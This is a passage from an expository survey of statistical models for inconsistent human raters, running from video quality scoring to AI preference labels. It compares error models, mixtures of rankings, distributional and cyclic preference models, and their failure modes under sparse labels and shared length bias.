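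Li and colleagues also compared the methods on 22 datasets. Their model fitted the scores best and gave the narrowest confidence intervals every time. Rejecting viewers with BT.500 widened the average interval in 13 datasets, compared with a plain average of all viewers, and left it the same in eight. It narrowed the interval only in the Netflix dataset with the scrambled scores. Throwing away careful viewers' scores reduces precision, and most of these studies had few bad viewers to remove.

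The advantage of modelling errors depends on their being concentrated in certain raters. When Li and Bampis replaced scores at random across all viewers, their model did no better than the older methods. This matters for preference labels because, in the four-task retest by Abercrombie and colleagues, self-agreement varied between raters only slightly more than it would by chance, so weighting them by their estimated consistency would have gained little.

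Most viewers in such tests score each clip once, so the "inconsistency" $v_i$ mainly measures how far their scores depart from other people's, after allowing for bias, rather than from their own earlier scores. Someone who gave the same unusual scores every time would still get a high value. That may be acceptable for blurry video, where viewers broadly agree on what looks bad, but less so for replies about politics or grief.

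Current international recommendations include both screening observers and modelling their errors. BT.500 (ITU, 2023) still has a section on screening observers after the test. ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) includes an average that subtracts each observer's bias and weights observers by consistency, as well as an annex on screening after the experiment. Researchers now use the model instead of rejection, as in *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Rendered Human Avatar Videos* (2024).

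### Models for differences that are not errors

All the models so far use a single set of scores, so they treat any stable view that differs from those scores as noise. Several alternatives add structure to the model of preferences instead of the model of errors.

One approach, used by Chawla and colleagues, is to assume that each choice comes from one of a few hidden rankings. Each ranking is a set of scores with its own share of the choices and rate of random answers. In human data on whom a runaway car should hit, they found three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the choices, favored sparing children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favored sparing doctors, executives and other law-abiding, high-status people over them. A single ranking would average these two into a view that few people hold. The third, with 15%, had no clear interpretation. In most of their tests on language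 models, a mixture of rankings predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking did, but in simulations it became unreliable with five hidden rankings.

Another approach is to give each output a range of scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell introduced this method, called distributional preference learning, in 2024 to deal with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is. Suppose half of raters give a sarcastic reply a score of +2 and the other half −2, while everyone gives a bland reply 0. Both replies average 0, but against a reply that everyone scores at +1, the sarcastic one wins 39% of the time and the bland one 27%. Against a reply that everyone scores at −1, they win 61% and 73%. The sarcastic reply's win rates stay closer to 50%, which the model can represent as a wider range.

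A reply that everyone finds hard to judge can have the same win rates as one that divides raters. Repeated items distinguish the two cases. In the comparison with the +1 reply, divided raters would agree with themselves 76% of the time and with each other 52%. If every rater were equally undecided, both figures would be 52%.

*NUTMEG*, the model with a separate answer for each known group of raters, assumes that each rater either gives their group's label or answers in a personal pattern unrelated to the item. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens tested it on simulated labels from 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group. Its estimates of the raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an earlier model with one correct answer per item.

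The smaller the minority, the more labels each item needs. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item were enough to recover its view 92% of the time, but at 10% even 15 were too few. On real data, classifiers trained on the model's labels predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than the alternatives did, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. The results also depend on how raters are grouped, because *NUTMEG* treats someone who disagrees with their own group as a poor rater.

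None of these models lets one person hold a cyclic preference. To allow that, an analyst can give each output a position $(x, y)$ in a plane as well as a score:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j\big)$$

In this model, if three outputs have equal scores and lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next 70% of the time. The model represents such a cycle as a preference, whereas HodgeRank, the method Xu and colleagues used, treats it as a sign of a bad rater.

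A cycle has no best output, which makes it difficult to train a chatbot on the result. The developer could aim for replies that win at least half the time against any alternative, which here would mean giving each of the three equally often. Choosing among replies at random would be odd for something like a tax question. The extra terms can also easily fit cycles that arose by chance if there are no repeated triads to check them.

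### Can one model cover every kind of inconsistency?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a richer noise model isn't enough to address their concerns about unstable preferences. They agree that models like this exist, including Bradley–Terry with rater-specific terms and reward models with item-level effects, but think different kinds of answer need different treatment. They would exclude or down-weight answers from people with no preference, improve the questions when people construct a preference on the spot, and train on genuine preferences. A single noise scale can't distinguish an answer that is uninformative about someone's values from one that is informative as long as the wording stays the same.

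They add that inconsistency is skewed towards permissive harm ratings, and they think standard noise models handle this skew especially badly. This part of their case is weaker, because the video model already has a bias term for each viewer, and the same term would absorb a rater's tendency to give low harm scores. But Li and colleagues set the average bias to zero, so their model can't show whether the strict or the lenient raters are right.

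A rater with no opinion and a rater who finds two replies equally good will both choose reply A about half the time. Only the second rater's labels give any evidence about the replies, which is that their scores are close. A model could easily treat the two raters differently, but their choices alone don't show which is which. An "unsure" button separate from "equally good" would help distinguish them.

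Better data can resolve other cases. Suppose three raters all choose A 75% of the time. The first leans towards A. The second firmly prefers A but guesses half the time. The third always chooses A under one wording of the instructions and picks at random under another, and sees each wording equally often. If the company repeats the item with the same wording, the first two each repeat their earlier choice 62.5% of the time, and the third does so 75% of the time. If it changes the wording, the third rater's figure falls to 50%. Clear-cut items can distinguish the first two raters, because only the second will guess on those too. So richer models can resolve much of the objection, but only with repeats, varied wording and clear-cut items, which most preference datasets don't have.

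### Where modelling fails

A model can't estimate a rater's errors well from only a few labels. Someone with an error rate of 15% has a 23% chance of making no errors on nine items, about the number that participants labeled in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and would then look perfect even to a company that knew every right answer. Aczel and colleagues found that BBQ did no better than the plain model when there were few raters or few comparisons per rater. They also suggest that Crowd-BT did poorly on their image data because the crowd raters had each made fewer than 40 comparisons.

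The usual remedy is to pull each rater's estimate towards the group average, more strongly when the rater has fewer labels. *PEBS* (2026) applies this to the terms that calibrate a reward model to each rater. If the group average counts as much as 40 labels, a rater's own record makes up 18% of the estimate when they have nine labels and 96% when they have 1,000. This prevents extreme weights, but it also makes the model treat most occasional raters almost identically.

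Shared biases are harder to correct. Randomizing the order of the answers balances out position bias, even if all raters lean the same way. Length bias is hard to separate from real preference, because some people do want a longer answer. An analyst could add a length term for each rater, but would then have to decide how much of it to subtract.

Modelling can even make the effect of a shared bias worse. Suppose two of five raters always choose the longer reply, which is the better one half the time. The other three read carefully and make independent errors on 20% of pairs. A majority vote is right 75% of the time. But the first two raters always agree, while any two careful raters agree on only 68% of pairs. With plenty of labels and one error rate per rater, Dawid and Skene's method converges on the longer reply as the true answer for every pair. It estimates an error rate of zero for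 the first two raters and 50% for the careful ones. The careful raters' labels therefore get no weight, and the method's accuracy is only 50%.

Repeating items would not reveal the two raters who pick the longer reply. The company would need to include some pairs in which the shorter reply is clearly better, and set the correct answers to those pairs before fitting the model.
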